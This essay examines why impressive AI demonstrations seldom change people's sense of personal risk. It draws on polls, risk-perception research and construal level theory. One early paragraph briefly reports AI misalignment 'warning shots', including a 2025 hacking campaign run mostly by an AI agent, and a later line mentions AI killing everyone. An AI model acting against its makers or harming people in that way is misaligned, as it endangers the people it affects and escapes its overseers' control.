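# Why impressive AI demonstrations rarely change people's sense of personal stakes

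## What has to happen between seeing an AI demonstration and feeling personally at stake?

Many people who see what current AI systems can do conclude that AI will change society but still expect their own lives to stay much the same. Similarly, research on how people judge dangers has found that they rate most risks as larger for others than for themselves. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) describes a 1999 survey of the Swedish population in which respondents saw the risks of information technology mainly as risks to other people. This surprised Sjöberg because earlier studies had found similar ratings of personal risk and risk to others for most technologies, with large differences mainly for habits such as smoking and drinking.

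A capability demonstration is any event that shows people what an AI system can do, such as a video, a test result, a news report, or an afternoon spent trying the system. Personal stakes are what a person believes they stand to lose or gain. The self–society gap is the difference between how much people expect or fear an effect on society and how much they expect or fear it for themselves. The gap can run in either direction. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, found that British and American workers were more pessimistic about society than about themselves, while Danish and Indian workers were more pessimistic about themselves than about society.

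A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could alert people to a larger danger, though writers on AI safety define the term differently. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), uses it for a public display of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions without threatening humanity's survival. The forum's topic page reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones, and calls lesser events "warning signs". The first, broader definition covers cases such as the one in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2025 hacking campaign in which an AI agent carried out most of the operation on its own before its developer, Anthropic, partly disrupted it. Any warning shot of that kind is also an unwelcome capability demonstration.

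The following example is invented, and nothing in it is alarming. A dental hygienist is having Sunday lunch with her nephew, who writes booking software for small businesses. He opens an AI system on his laptop and describes an appointment calendar for a clinic in two sentences. Ten minutes later she is clicking through a working program. She is astonished, and on Monday she tells her colleagues that AI is going to change everything. But she keeps the same job and savings plan, and she doesn't sign up for training or write to a politician. If a pollster called her that week, she would say that AI worries her, and she would mean it.

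### Six beliefs between the feat and the stake

For the hygienist to feel that she herself has something to lose or gain, she has to believe roughly this:

1. The feat is real, with no trick and no lucky run.
2. The skill carries over to tasks other than the one she watched.
3. Employers or governments will deploy the system.
4. It will reach her own work or town.
5. It will harm or help her when it gets there.
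6. It will do so soon.

Psychologists have long described persuasion as a sequence of this sort. The social psychologist William McGuire, who built on persuasion research done at Yale in the 1940s and 1950s, counted twelve steps between exposure to a message and a lasting change in the person, each depending on success at all the earlier ones. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a short summary of his model, compares a campaign to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. When beliefs come in degrees, the whole chain is usually less likely than its weakest link. Someone who thinks each of the six beliefs is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 26 percent, so she can find every belief likely and still think that it probably won't happen to her.

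What a demonstration supports directly is the belief that the feat is real. Whether people take the skill to carry over is a separate question, and Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure it. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer some question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. If b(x | f) is the belief that model f will get question x right, and b(x | x′, f) is the same belief after seeing its answer to x′, the quantity of interest is the change:

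Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The questions came from 79 test tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs, Δ was zero, meaning that seeing the model succeed or fail on one question didn't change people's expectations about the other. Changes were so rare that the researchers had to steer the survey towards pairs likely to produce them, and they collected 18,972 examples this way.

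People do draw strong conclusions within a field. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, had people predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems, then revealed its result on another problem. Success on a problem that humans find hard raised expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them most. This is a sensible way to judge a pupil, but it misled people about ChatGPT 3.5, whose results were unrelated to how hard humans found the problems. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that their findings fit with those of Vafa and colleagues if people see some abilities as related (mathematics and physics, say) and others as unrelated (mathematics and literature). Both teams studied models much weaker than newer ones, and wider use since then may have changed how people generalise. But if the pattern still holds, the hygienist will think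 much better of AI at software and hardly differently of AI in a dental clinic.

She is partly wrong to stop there, because the demonstration is evidence about more than one kind of task. Vafa and colleagues point out that the same language model that helps engineers write code can also summarise the notes from a medical appointment, so it could also be useful in a clinic. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that success on an apparently new task does not by itself establish that a model will reliably handle more demanding ones, since the task may closely resemble material from its training. Some caution is therefore reasonable.

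A March 2026 Anthropic study of the labour market found that AI was being used for only a fraction of the work it could feasibly do, which gives people another legitimate reason to feel unaffected. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives and data entry specialists. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, although it did see signs that firms in exposed occupations had slowed their hiring of young workers. AI is moving so fast that the March figures may already understate its reach. The ranking of occupations is more likely to last, and workers seem to have a fair idea of it. In Jacobs's survey, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI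 would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

The remaining questions are whether the change would help or harm the hygienist, and when it would come. A system that reaches the clinic might take over her paperwork and leave her better off, so she can't tell from its arrival alone whether to be worried or pleased. And a change she expects in fifteen years may not feel like hers at all, according to research on psychological distance, which is how far an event seems from oneself in the here and now.

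### One demonstration, two people

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the later beliefs matter. The six beliefs can be combined into three probabilities over a fixed period, say ten years: that AI has the capability, that it comes into the person's own work if it does, and that the person loses out if it comes. Their product is the personal risk. In this example, the lunchtime demonstration raises both the hygienist's and her nephew's belief in the capability from 0.60 to 0.95 and changes nothing else.

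| | Belief in the capability | Deployment in their work | Loss if deployed | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygienist, before | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Hygienist, after | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.7% |
| Nephew, before | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Nephew, after | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |

They have changed their minds about AI by the same large amount, and both personal risks have grown by 58 percent. In percentage points, though, the hygienist's has risen by 2.1 and the nephew's by 14. Few people would rearrange their lives over 2.1 points. Meanwhile, if she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a system this capable would put many programmers out of work, her forecast for them rises from 48 to 76 percent. Her self–society gap has widened a great deal without any mistake on her part.

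Further demonstrations can also raise these risks only so far. Even if the hygienist became completely certain of the capability, her risk would reach only 6 percent, because the other two factors multiply to 0.06. The nephew's would reach 40 percent. A more impressive program at the next lunch would therefore barely raise her risk. But if she learned that the company that owns her clinic had signed a contract for an AI system, and her estimate of deployment rose from 0.3 to 0.9, her risk would rise from 5.7 to about 17 percent. That news is dull, but it would raise her risk more than five times as much as the demonstration did.

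The sum is too simple in holding deployment and loss fixed. A system that builds software in ten minutes is also cheaper and more tempting to buy, so the demonstration ought to have raised those numbers a little as well. The sum also counts only one route to harm. The hygienist could keep her job and still end up lending her nephew money. The most serious limit concerns the danger described in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which says that AI more intelligent than all humans would probably kill everyone. That harm wouldn't depend on AI reaching a particular clinic. Anyone who thinks it has a 10 percent chance of happening in their lifetime should put their own chance of dying from it at roughly 10 percent, however different their work is from the demonstrated task. The sum can therefore justify calm about one's job, but not alarm for humanity combined with calm about oneself.

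### Concern, personal risk, policy and behaviour

Whether a demonstration "worked" depends on which outcome the researcher measures, and four are often confused: concern for society, perceived personal risk, support for policy, and behaviour. American polls from the late summer of 2026 give examples of the first three, though their figures aren't evidence of what people do. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, which is a general attitude. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, which is personal risk. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is a view on policy. The hygienist could agree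 with the majority on the first and third questions and still answer no to the second.

Researchers mix up personal risk and risk to society without meaning to. According to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), most studies of how people perceive AI risks use one generalised rating, such as a scale from not risky to risky. Sjöberg reported that people who aren't told whose risk to rate seem to rate the risk to people in general, so much of the research on AI risk perception is probably about society. Even careful measures mix the two. Jacobs built separate indices of personal and societal threat, but two of the four items in the personal index concern job numbers and job quality in the respondent's industry. A study of image generators by Oppenlaender and colleagues suggests that the distinction matters in practice. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*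 (2026), the study found that people knew of societal risks such as job displacement but were "oblivious of the potential personal risks", such as legal trouble over copyright.

Sjöberg found that for risks people think they control, such as smoking, demand for public action went with the perceived risk to others. For technological and environmental risks, over which people feel little control, it went more with the perceived risk to themselves. AI could fit either group. A chatbot that people choose to open resembles a lifestyle risk, and Swedes in 1999 seem to have thought of their computers that way. An AI system that an employer or a government imposes more closely resembles a technological risk, such as a power station. If people come to see AI mainly in the second way, the hygienist's 5.7 percent could matter politically as well as privately.

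Acting on a threat takes further steps. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) divides the path to a precaution into seven stages: unaware, aware but unengaged, undecided, decided against acting, decided to act, acting, and keeping it up. The hygienist is at the second stage. She has heard and is impressed, but has never considered whether she should do anything. Weinstein and colleagues think this stage is common. In a 1986 survey in a region with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, half the respondents had never thought about testing their homes, although all said they knew what radon was and most answered over half of a set of knowledge questions correctly. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the media do much to make people aware of a hazard and get them thinking about it, but much less after that. They argue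 that people leave the unengaged stage when something makes the threat personally relevant, such as individual messages or neighbours who are already weighing what to do.

*Warning shots*, another EA Forum essay, gives a good example of this. The writer ate at his local pizzeria several times a week despite knowing it was bad for him. When a routine blood test at work showed high triglycerides, he changed his habits almost at once. He already knew the risks of eating so much pizza, but the test gave him new information about his own body. A capability demonstration, however impressive, contains no such information about the person watching.

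He also knew that the next step was to eat less pizza. Weinstein and colleagues stress that people who have decided to act still need time, resources and detailed instructions. A homeowner worried about radon can buy a test, but it is much less obvious what a hygienist worried about AI would buy, sign or stop doing. Inaction alone is therefore weak evidence that a person feels safe.

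## How far apart are people's expectations for society and for themselves, and is the gap a mistake?

In American polls from 2026, seven or eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while fewer than one in three workers feared for their own jobs. That fear is growing, but the gap isn't clearly narrowing. Most of the gap could exist without anyone being mistaken, although a few studies suggest that people do underestimate their own exposure.

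### What people told the pollsters

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a phone survey of 1,397 American adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026, in which 70 percent thought that AI's progress would probably mean fewer job opportunities. Of the 800 respondents who had jobs, 30 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48 percent were not concerned at all. Among white-collar workers, 71 percent expected fewer opportunities, as did 73 percent of blue-collar workers, so the gap doesn't arise because the first figure includes retired people.

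Other American polls found similar results. In the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that Park reported, 71 percent, up from 64 percent in August 2024, expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years (question wording in Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years.

The 27 percent of workers in Saad's article were worried about technology in general, not AI in particular. Gallup surveyed 1,200 adults for that poll between 3 and 24 August, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The report gives the share who were worried as 34 percent among those aged 18 to 44 and 19 percent among those aged 45 and over. Only 24 percent feared a layoff, so some workers must have taken "obsolete" to mean something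 less immediate than dismissal.

Workers sound calmer when asked what they expect than when asked what they worry about. Another Gallup survey, conducted in February 2026, covered 23,717 employees (WICPA, *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds*, 2026). About 18 percent thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15 percent in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026).

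All these comparisons are rough because the questions cover different periods, and because they ask what people believe will happen to the country but mostly what they worry about for themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) avoided these differences by asking 5,119 adults in February 2026 whether AI's impact over the next twenty years would be positive or negative, once for society and once for them personally. For society, 40 percent said negative and 16 percent positive. For themselves, 31 percent said negative and 23 percent positive. With matched wording, the gap in negative answers is nine points, compared with forty in Quinnipiac's poll.

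*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken from 17 to 20 April 2026, which asked whether AI helps or hurts various things. "Hurts" beat "helps" by 35 points for job creation, 15 for the national economy, 5 for people's daily lives and 4 for the voter's own life. Views became less negative as the questions came closer to the voter's own life. But the questions also differed in subject, and privacy, which is a personal matter too, had the worst margin at 50 points.

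The fairest comparison in that poll is between people's daily lives and the voter's own life. Asked about people's daily lives, 38 percent of voters said AI hurts, 33 percent said it helps, and 28 percent saw no difference. Asked about their own lives, 30 percent said it hurts, 26 percent said it helps, and 43 percent saw no difference. So voters thought AI made less difference to them than to other people, for better or worse. They didn't expect to do better out of AI than others, which would be a stronger belief and harder to defend.

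Pollsters can make the public look frightened or relaxed about AI by leaving out or offering a "no difference" answer. Quinnipiac University offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55 percent chose harm.

Polls usually publish totals, so readers can't tell whether the people worried about society are the same people who feel safe themselves. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, compared each person's concern about society with their concern about their own life. Of 403 American participants in October 2025, 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives, and 54 percent were equally concerned about both. However, these answers don't measure how likely people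 think harm is. A person might think AI is as likely to hurt her as anyone else and still be more concerned about society, because society has hundreds of millions of people in it.

### Outside the United States

The gap also appears in Europe, though its size varies with the method. SWPS University, in Poland, surveyed a representative sample of 1,029 adults online in September and October 2025. Respondents rated, from 0 (impossible) to 100 (certain), the likelihood that AI would harm the working or private life of several groups of people in the coming months or years. On average, they rated the risk to themselves and those close to them 1.2 points lower than the risk to an average resident of their town, 2.4 points lower than the risk to the average Pole, and 3.7 points lower than the risk to the average person in the world. The pattern held across age, education and employment status,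 but these gaps are small. Women's ratings were 4.9 points higher than men's overall, a larger difference than any of the gaps between oneself and others.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found in *The End of Work Feels Near* that a majority of people in Germany and the United States saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. These results are close to those of the American polls of 2026, although the first version of the paper dates from July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

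Jacobs found that in Denmark, and especially in India, workers who actively used AI saw more threat to their own jobs than other workers did, by 0.28 standard deviations, and less threat to society, by 0.17. Among these AI users, the gap between societal and personal threat was smaller or reversed. A fixed habit of assuming that bad things happen to other people would not produce that difference, so people's circumstances seem to matter too.

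### Fear for one's own job is rising, and the gap is not clearly closing

Quinnipiac and Gallup have each put nearly the same questions to Americans more than once.

| Percent who expect or fear this | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: fewer job opportunities | – | 56 | 70 |
| Quinnipiac University: AI makes own job obsolete | 24 | 21 | 30 |
| Gallup: AI reduces US jobs within ten years | – | 73 | 79 |
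| Gallup: technology makes own job obsolete | 22 | 20 | 27 |

In both pollsters' surveys, concern about one's own job fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, then rose by seven to nine points in a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) shows that the share who were very concerned rose from 6 to 10 percent in that last year. Gallup's series goes back further, with 13 percent in 2017 and 15 percent in 2021. Personal fear is rising and is now higher than at any earlier point in either series.

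Whether the gap is narrowing depends on how one measures it. In Quinnipiac's polls it grew from 35 to 40 percentage points, a change within sampling error, as expectations for society rose faster. In Gallup's it stayed almost the same, at 53 points and then 52. As a ratio, though, the gap has narrowed. For every hundred people who expected fewer jobs, Quinnipiac found about 38 who feared for their own in 2025 and 43 in 2026, and Gallup found about 27 and then 34. Because 79 percent of Gallup's respondents already expect fewer jobs, that figure has limited room to rise, and further growth in personal fear would eventually have to narrow the gap in points too. Two pollsters' results over a few years are weak evidence for a trend, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable surveys on AI are rare.

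Between 2021 and 2023, the share of US workers who told Gallup they worried about their own jobs becoming obsolete rose from 15 to 22 percent. The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023) reports that nearly all of the increase came from graduates. Worry more than doubled among graduates and stayed at a little over 20 percent among workers without degrees. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period and was good at the kind of writing and analysis that graduates do for a living. The timing suggests that people do apply a demonstration to themselves when it shows the work they do, though two polls can't prove it.

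### Nearly everyone can be right

Suppose AI eliminates one in ten of today's jobs over the next ten years, and every worker knows this and faces the same 10 percent risk. If a pollster asks whether there will be fewer jobs, all of them should say yes. If the pollster asks whether they will probably lose their own, all of them should say no. The self–society gap is then 100 points, the largest possible, even though nobody has made a mistake.

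The result changes if workers know whose jobs will go. Then the one in ten who will lose their jobs should say so, and the gap is 90 points. The same calculation for larger losses looks like this:

| Share of jobs AI eliminates | Should expect fewer jobs | Should expect to lose their own, if all run the same risk | Should expect to lose their own, if all know who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
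| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The question about the country measures how many people expect any loss of jobs, so someone who expects AI to remove 2 percent of jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects it to remove 80 percent. The answer to the question about oneself depends on how large the loss will be and who will bear it. Quinnipiac's 30 percent would be roughly accurate if AI were going to eliminate about three jobs in ten and workers knew which ones. If it were going to eliminate one in ten, 30 percent would be too many people worrying, unless they were worrying about a small chance of losing their jobs, which is also reasonable when the loss would be severe.

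There can also be fewer jobs without anyone losing one. Imagine an office of a hundred clerks where three leave each year for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, and the firm uses AI instead of replacing them. After ten years there are seventy clerks. Three in ten of the jobs have gone, and every clerk who said "fewer jobs, but not mine" was right. The losers are the people whom the firm would have hired. The Anthropic study's signs of slower hiring of young workers would fit this pattern, and so would the answers of the youngest adults in Quinnipiac's poll, those born from 1997 to 2008. Of these, 81 percent expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation, but only 26 percent of those with jobs feared for the one they had. (That second figure is shaky, since the poll had only 800 workers to divide among the generations, and Gallup's poll found younger workers more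 worried than older ones.)

In Quinnipiac's poll, white-collar and blue-collar workers were equally likely to expect fewer opportunities, but 32 percent of white-collar workers were concerned about their own job, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers. Sixty percent of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all. This fits the sensible ranking of occupations in Jacobs's survey. But a sensible ranking doesn't show that the estimates are right, since everyone's could be too low by half without changing the order.

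Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, makes the general point about the level. Calling the gap optimism requires knowing that workers' true risk is higher than they think, and nobody has yet observed that risk. Ford used a Pew survey from December 2022, in which workers said whether AI would have a major effect on workers generally and on themselves over twenty years. About 71 percent expected a major effect on workers and 40 percent on themselves. He then estimated a "translation rate" θ, which describes how much more likely a worker was to expect a major effect on himself if he expected one on workers generally:

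personal rating = θ × societal rating + the worker's other characteristics + chance

θ measures how much people apply their beliefs about workers generally to themselves, and it would be 1 if they applied them fully. Ford estimated it at about 0.45. But he shows that θ would be below 1 even if every worker judged his own risk perfectly, because risks differ from job to job for reasons that have little to do with a worker's opinion of the economy. A low θ therefore isn't enough to tell a roofer who is right to feel safe from a paralegal who is wrong to feel safe.

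Ford argues that comparing heavy and light users of AI avoids this problem. Among workers who expected a major effect on others, about 49 percent of light users and 59 percent of heavy users expected one on themselves. He concludes that experience with AI leads people to expect it to affect them personally, and that the gap is a "lagging indicator" which will close as more people use AI. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. People in exposed jobs use AI more, so heavy users may simply face more risk, and Ford concedes that his data can't rule that out. The survey also took place less than a month after ChatGPT's release, when "heavy use" meant something quite different from what it means now. And workers who expect a major effect may be looking forward to it. More recent data are consistent with Ford's view, however. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, which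 draws on Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026, Makridis reports that frequent users are more than twice as likely as occasional ones to fear losing their job within five years.

### Comparative optimism and the case against it

Psychologists have long suspected that people misjudge how their own prospects compare with other people's. Comparative optimism means rating one's own risk as lower than that of similar people. In the classic study, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than average to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Any one student could be right, since some students do drink less or study harder. But the students can't all have a below-average risk, so if nearly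 all of them say they do, some must be wrong.

SWPS University sees its Polish results as an example of this, and warns that people who see AI as a problem for others will put off preparing for it. It also notes that the difference usually shrinks when people compare themselves with someone close and similar to them, and grows when they compare themselves with a vague "average person". That matters for the job polls, in which respondents compare themselves with an entire country. The dental hygienist from the Sunday lunch may well be right if she thinks she is safer than workers in general, but she needs a reason to think she is safer than other hygienists. None of the polls described above asked workers to compare themselves with people in the same occupation.

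Harris and Hahn (2011) reply to this research in a paper that reuses Weinstein's title, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*. They argue that unbiased people can produce the same results, partly because of the answer scale. Suppose one of ten workers will lose her job to AI, and all ten know their fate. The average risk is 10 percent. A researcher asks each to rate their own risk against the average, from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The nine who are safe correctly answer −3 and the tenth correctly answers +3, so the group's average is −2.4, which looks like optimism. In percentage points the answers would have cancelled out, because nine people are 10 points below the average and one is 90 points above it, but the scale stops at +3. Nobody knows their fate this exactly, but a weaker version of the distortion arises whenever a bad event is uncommon and people have some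 idea whom it will hit.

Small samples add to the problem because they often include too few of the unlucky minority. People's habit of overestimating how common rare events are also adds to it. If AI is going to eliminate 10 percent of jobs and people guess 25 percent, a worker who correctly puts her own risk at 10 percent will seem optimistic about herself, when she is actually too pessimistic about everyone else.

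Respondents in the Polish survey rated each risk separately from 0 to 100, so the cramped scale isn't an issue there. Overestimating the risk to strangers could still explain the result, because people know little about the average person in the world and may therefore give an answer nearer the middle of the scale.

However, the wording of the Polish question makes the result harder to excuse. The first question asked about harm to "you or those closest to you", and named family and friends, while the others asked about one average person. AI is more likely to harm at least one person in a group than any particular member. If each person has a 20 percent chance of being harmed by AI, independently of the others, the chance that it harms at least one of five is 67 percent. Consistent answers would therefore have put the risk to respondents' own circle much higher than the risk to the average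 Pole, but respondents put it slightly lower. Perhaps most of them thought only of themselves and ignored the rest of the sentence. If they read it as written, they underrated the risk to their own circle, overrated the risk to the average person, or both.

The critique doesn't discredit all research on optimism. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of work, classifies studies by whether they compare people with others or compare a forecast with an outside standard, and by whether they examine groups or individuals. It concludes that the criticisms apply mainly to group comparisons with others, the kind used in the studies of Weinstein's students and the Polish respondents. Comparing one person's forecast with what later happened to that person avoids most of these problems.

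### What would show an error

For jobs, the closest thing to an outside standard today is an expert estimate of how much of an occupation machines can do. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) used such an estimate in a representative online survey in Germany. Workers on average underestimated the automation risk of their occupation, and those in the most automatable occupations underestimated it the most. A random group who were told the estimate for their occupation became more concerned.

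This is the best direct evidence that people underrate their own exposure, but part of the error in the most automatable jobs may come from ignorance rather than wishful thinking, because a worker who has no idea and guesses somewhere in the middle will underestimate a high figure. *Beliefs About Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) found that German tax-advice firms also systematically underestimated how much of their work machines could do. Telling the firms this raised their estimates of the risk but left their short-run hiring plans unchanged, which illustrates that a job can be automatable without anyone having lost it.

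In the German–American experiment by Arntz and colleagues, by contrast, concern fell when people were given scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market. The two experiments are compatible because, judged by the research available in 2022 and 2023, people were too worried about the economy as a whole and not worried enough about their own occupation. If so, part of the gap came from excessive pessimism about society. However, that research described much weaker AI systems, and the public's pessimism about the economy may now be more accurate than the reassuring findings.

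Actual job losses would be a better standard than expert estimates for judging workers' expectations, and so far they don't show that workers were too optimistic. Dixon (2026), in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 percent had found a job that didn't exist before AI. In 2023, 22 percent of workers had told Gallup they feared that technology would make their job obsolete. Workers seem to have worried too much, but everyone in Dixon's survey had a job, so it missed those who had lost one to AI and were still out of work. Three years is also a short time to test a fear about a whole career. Dixon warns that workers often can't tell whether AI caused a job loss, and that newer systems that act on their own may automate more.

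A proper test would record people's own forecasts as percentages, by occupation, and then follow the same people. Gallup's February 2026 survey comes close. Suppose the 18 percent of workers who thought losing their job within five years was "likely" put the chance at 60 percent on average, and everyone else put it at 5 percent. On average, workers would then have expected technology to eliminate about 15 percent of their jobs by early 2031 (0.18 × 60 + 0.82 × 5 = 14.9). They would have been too optimistic about themselves if the true figure turned out to be 30 percent, and too pessimistic if it were 5 percent, however wide the gap in the polls. The same comparison within an occupation would show whether hygienists were right to feel safe and programmers right to worry.

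It will be hard to tell which job losses are due to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. They found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The two are difficult to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7 in their data. A fair test would also have to follow people who were still at school in 2026. If firms shrink by not hiring, a survey of people who already have jobs will find that nearly all of them were right to feel safe, and will miss the people who were wrong to.

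## What is psychological distance, and has the theory held up?

People may feel safe from a change partly because it seems far away. The best-known account of this sense of distance is construal level theory, which the social psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman have developed since the late 1990s. It describes the ways an event can feel remote and claims that people picture remote events abstractly and near ones concretely. The description is still useful, but the claim has held up poorly when other researchers repeated the experiments.

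### Four ways for an event to feel far away

In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) measure psychological distance from the self in the here and now, along four dimensions. An event can be far off in time or in space. It is socially distant when it happens to other people, especially people unlike oneself, and distant in likelihood when it is improbable or imaginary.

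Trope and Liberman also hold that the four kinds of distance affect one another. Their 2010 review describes an experiment in which people looked at landscape photographs containing an arrow that pointed to a near or a far spot. Each arrow contained a word that suggested closeness, such as "tomorrow", "we" or "sure", or distance, such as "year", "others" or "maybe". People pressed a key to show where the arrow pointed, and they were faster when the word matched the place, as when "others" was on a far arrow or "we" on a near one. In another study, people expected to find a rare feline blood type in cats living far away and a common one in cats nearby. If this carries over to AI, we would expect someone who doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment to also picture it happening later, elsewhere and to other people.

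### Why distance should make thought abstract

A construal is a mental picture of something. A high-level construal keeps the features that give an event its meaning and leaves out the rest, while a low-level construal keeps the details. For example, someone who thinks of a mobile phone as "a communication device" leaves out its size. A high-level construal of an action is about why someone does it, and a low-level construal is about how.

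Trope and Liberman start from the sensible idea that goals hold up over distance better than details do. A plan to contact a friend next year will probably still make sense when the time comes, but a plan to email her may not, because the internet connection might be down that day. So it is useful to think about distant events in terms of goals. According to the theory, this becomes a habit, and people think abstractly about distant events even when they know the details. For example, the theory predicts that students will ignore how good the room for a guest lecture is until the date gets close, even if they know months ahead which room it will be and are sure it won't change.

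That last step goes beyond the common-sense idea that people are vague about things they know little about. Trope and Liberman say that distance has an effect even when people have the same information.

*The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, 2002) tested this on 84 students at New York University. The students imagined four occasions: a camping trip, a move to a new apartment, a yard sale and a friend's visit to the city. Some imagined them happening within days, and the rest imagined them many months away. For each occasion, all the students sorted the same 38 items, such as a tent, matches and marshmallows for the camping trip, into as many groups as they liked. Fewer groups meant broader and therefore more abstract categories. The students made 7.06 groups on average for the near occasions and 5.90 for the distant ones. The difference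 was clear for three of the four occasions, but for the apartment it was small enough to be due to chance.

The field's usual test comes from a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope. Thirty-two people imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions.

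### What the theory predicts about AI demonstrations

Psychological distance describes how far away a particular event feels, and a capability demonstration involves two events, the feat and its eventual effect on the viewer's life. When the dental hygienist watched her nephew's laptop at Sunday lunch, the feat was happening then, on the lunch table in front of her, in the hands of a relative, and it plainly worked. But a change at her clinic was still distant in all four ways. The table applies the same definitions to three common kinds of demonstration. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems.

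| | Time | Place | People | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark record | Near: it has happened | Far: a company's computers | Far: questions for specialists | Mixed: a definite score with an unclear practical meaning |
| Lab video | Mixed: already filmed, but the product may come later | Far: the company's premises | Far: the company's own staff | Mixed: viewers may suspect editing |
| Hands-on trial | Near | Near | Near: the viewer's own task | Near: it works or fails in front of them |
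| Effect on the viewer's life, after any of these | No date | Perhaps not their town | Perhaps other workers | Uncertain |

The theory predicts that people will keep the gist of a benchmark record, something like "AI now beats the experts", and lose the details of what the test involved. The gist supports broad conclusions about society but contains nothing about a hygienist's working day. People may also be too confident in those conclusions. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) argues that people can be as confident about the distant future as about the near future, or more so, because they leave out the small details that would make them doubt a forecast.

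On this theory, the detail in a lab video shouldn't help much. Viewers who watch a robot fold one shirt in somebody else's laboratory should still come away with the general idea that robots will do housework, just as the students overlook a lecture room they already know about. A hands-on trial should turn attention to how the tool works, including what to type, how long the answer takes and what mistakes it makes, such as putting an appointment on the wrong day.

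Trope and Liberman say that psychological distance gives more weight to how a person feels about something in the abstract. In their example, "helping another person" sounds better than giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night, so the same act should look more attractive from a distance. "Cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam, so that act should look worse from a distance. The theory therefore doesn't imply that bringing AI closer will alarm people.

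Suppose the hygienist rates "AI replaces human workers" at −3 and "AI fills in the insurance forms" at +1. If the abstract picture gets 80 percent of the weight when AI seems far away and 30 percent when it seems close, with the concrete picture getting the rest, her overall feeling about AI is −2.2 at a distance and −0.2 close up. A call-centre worker who rates "AI cures diseases" at +3 and "AI listens to my calls" at −2 would go from +2.0 to −0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a hands-on trial could calm one person and alarm another. Predicting its effect on someone requires knowing how they feel about both the abstract and the concrete picture.

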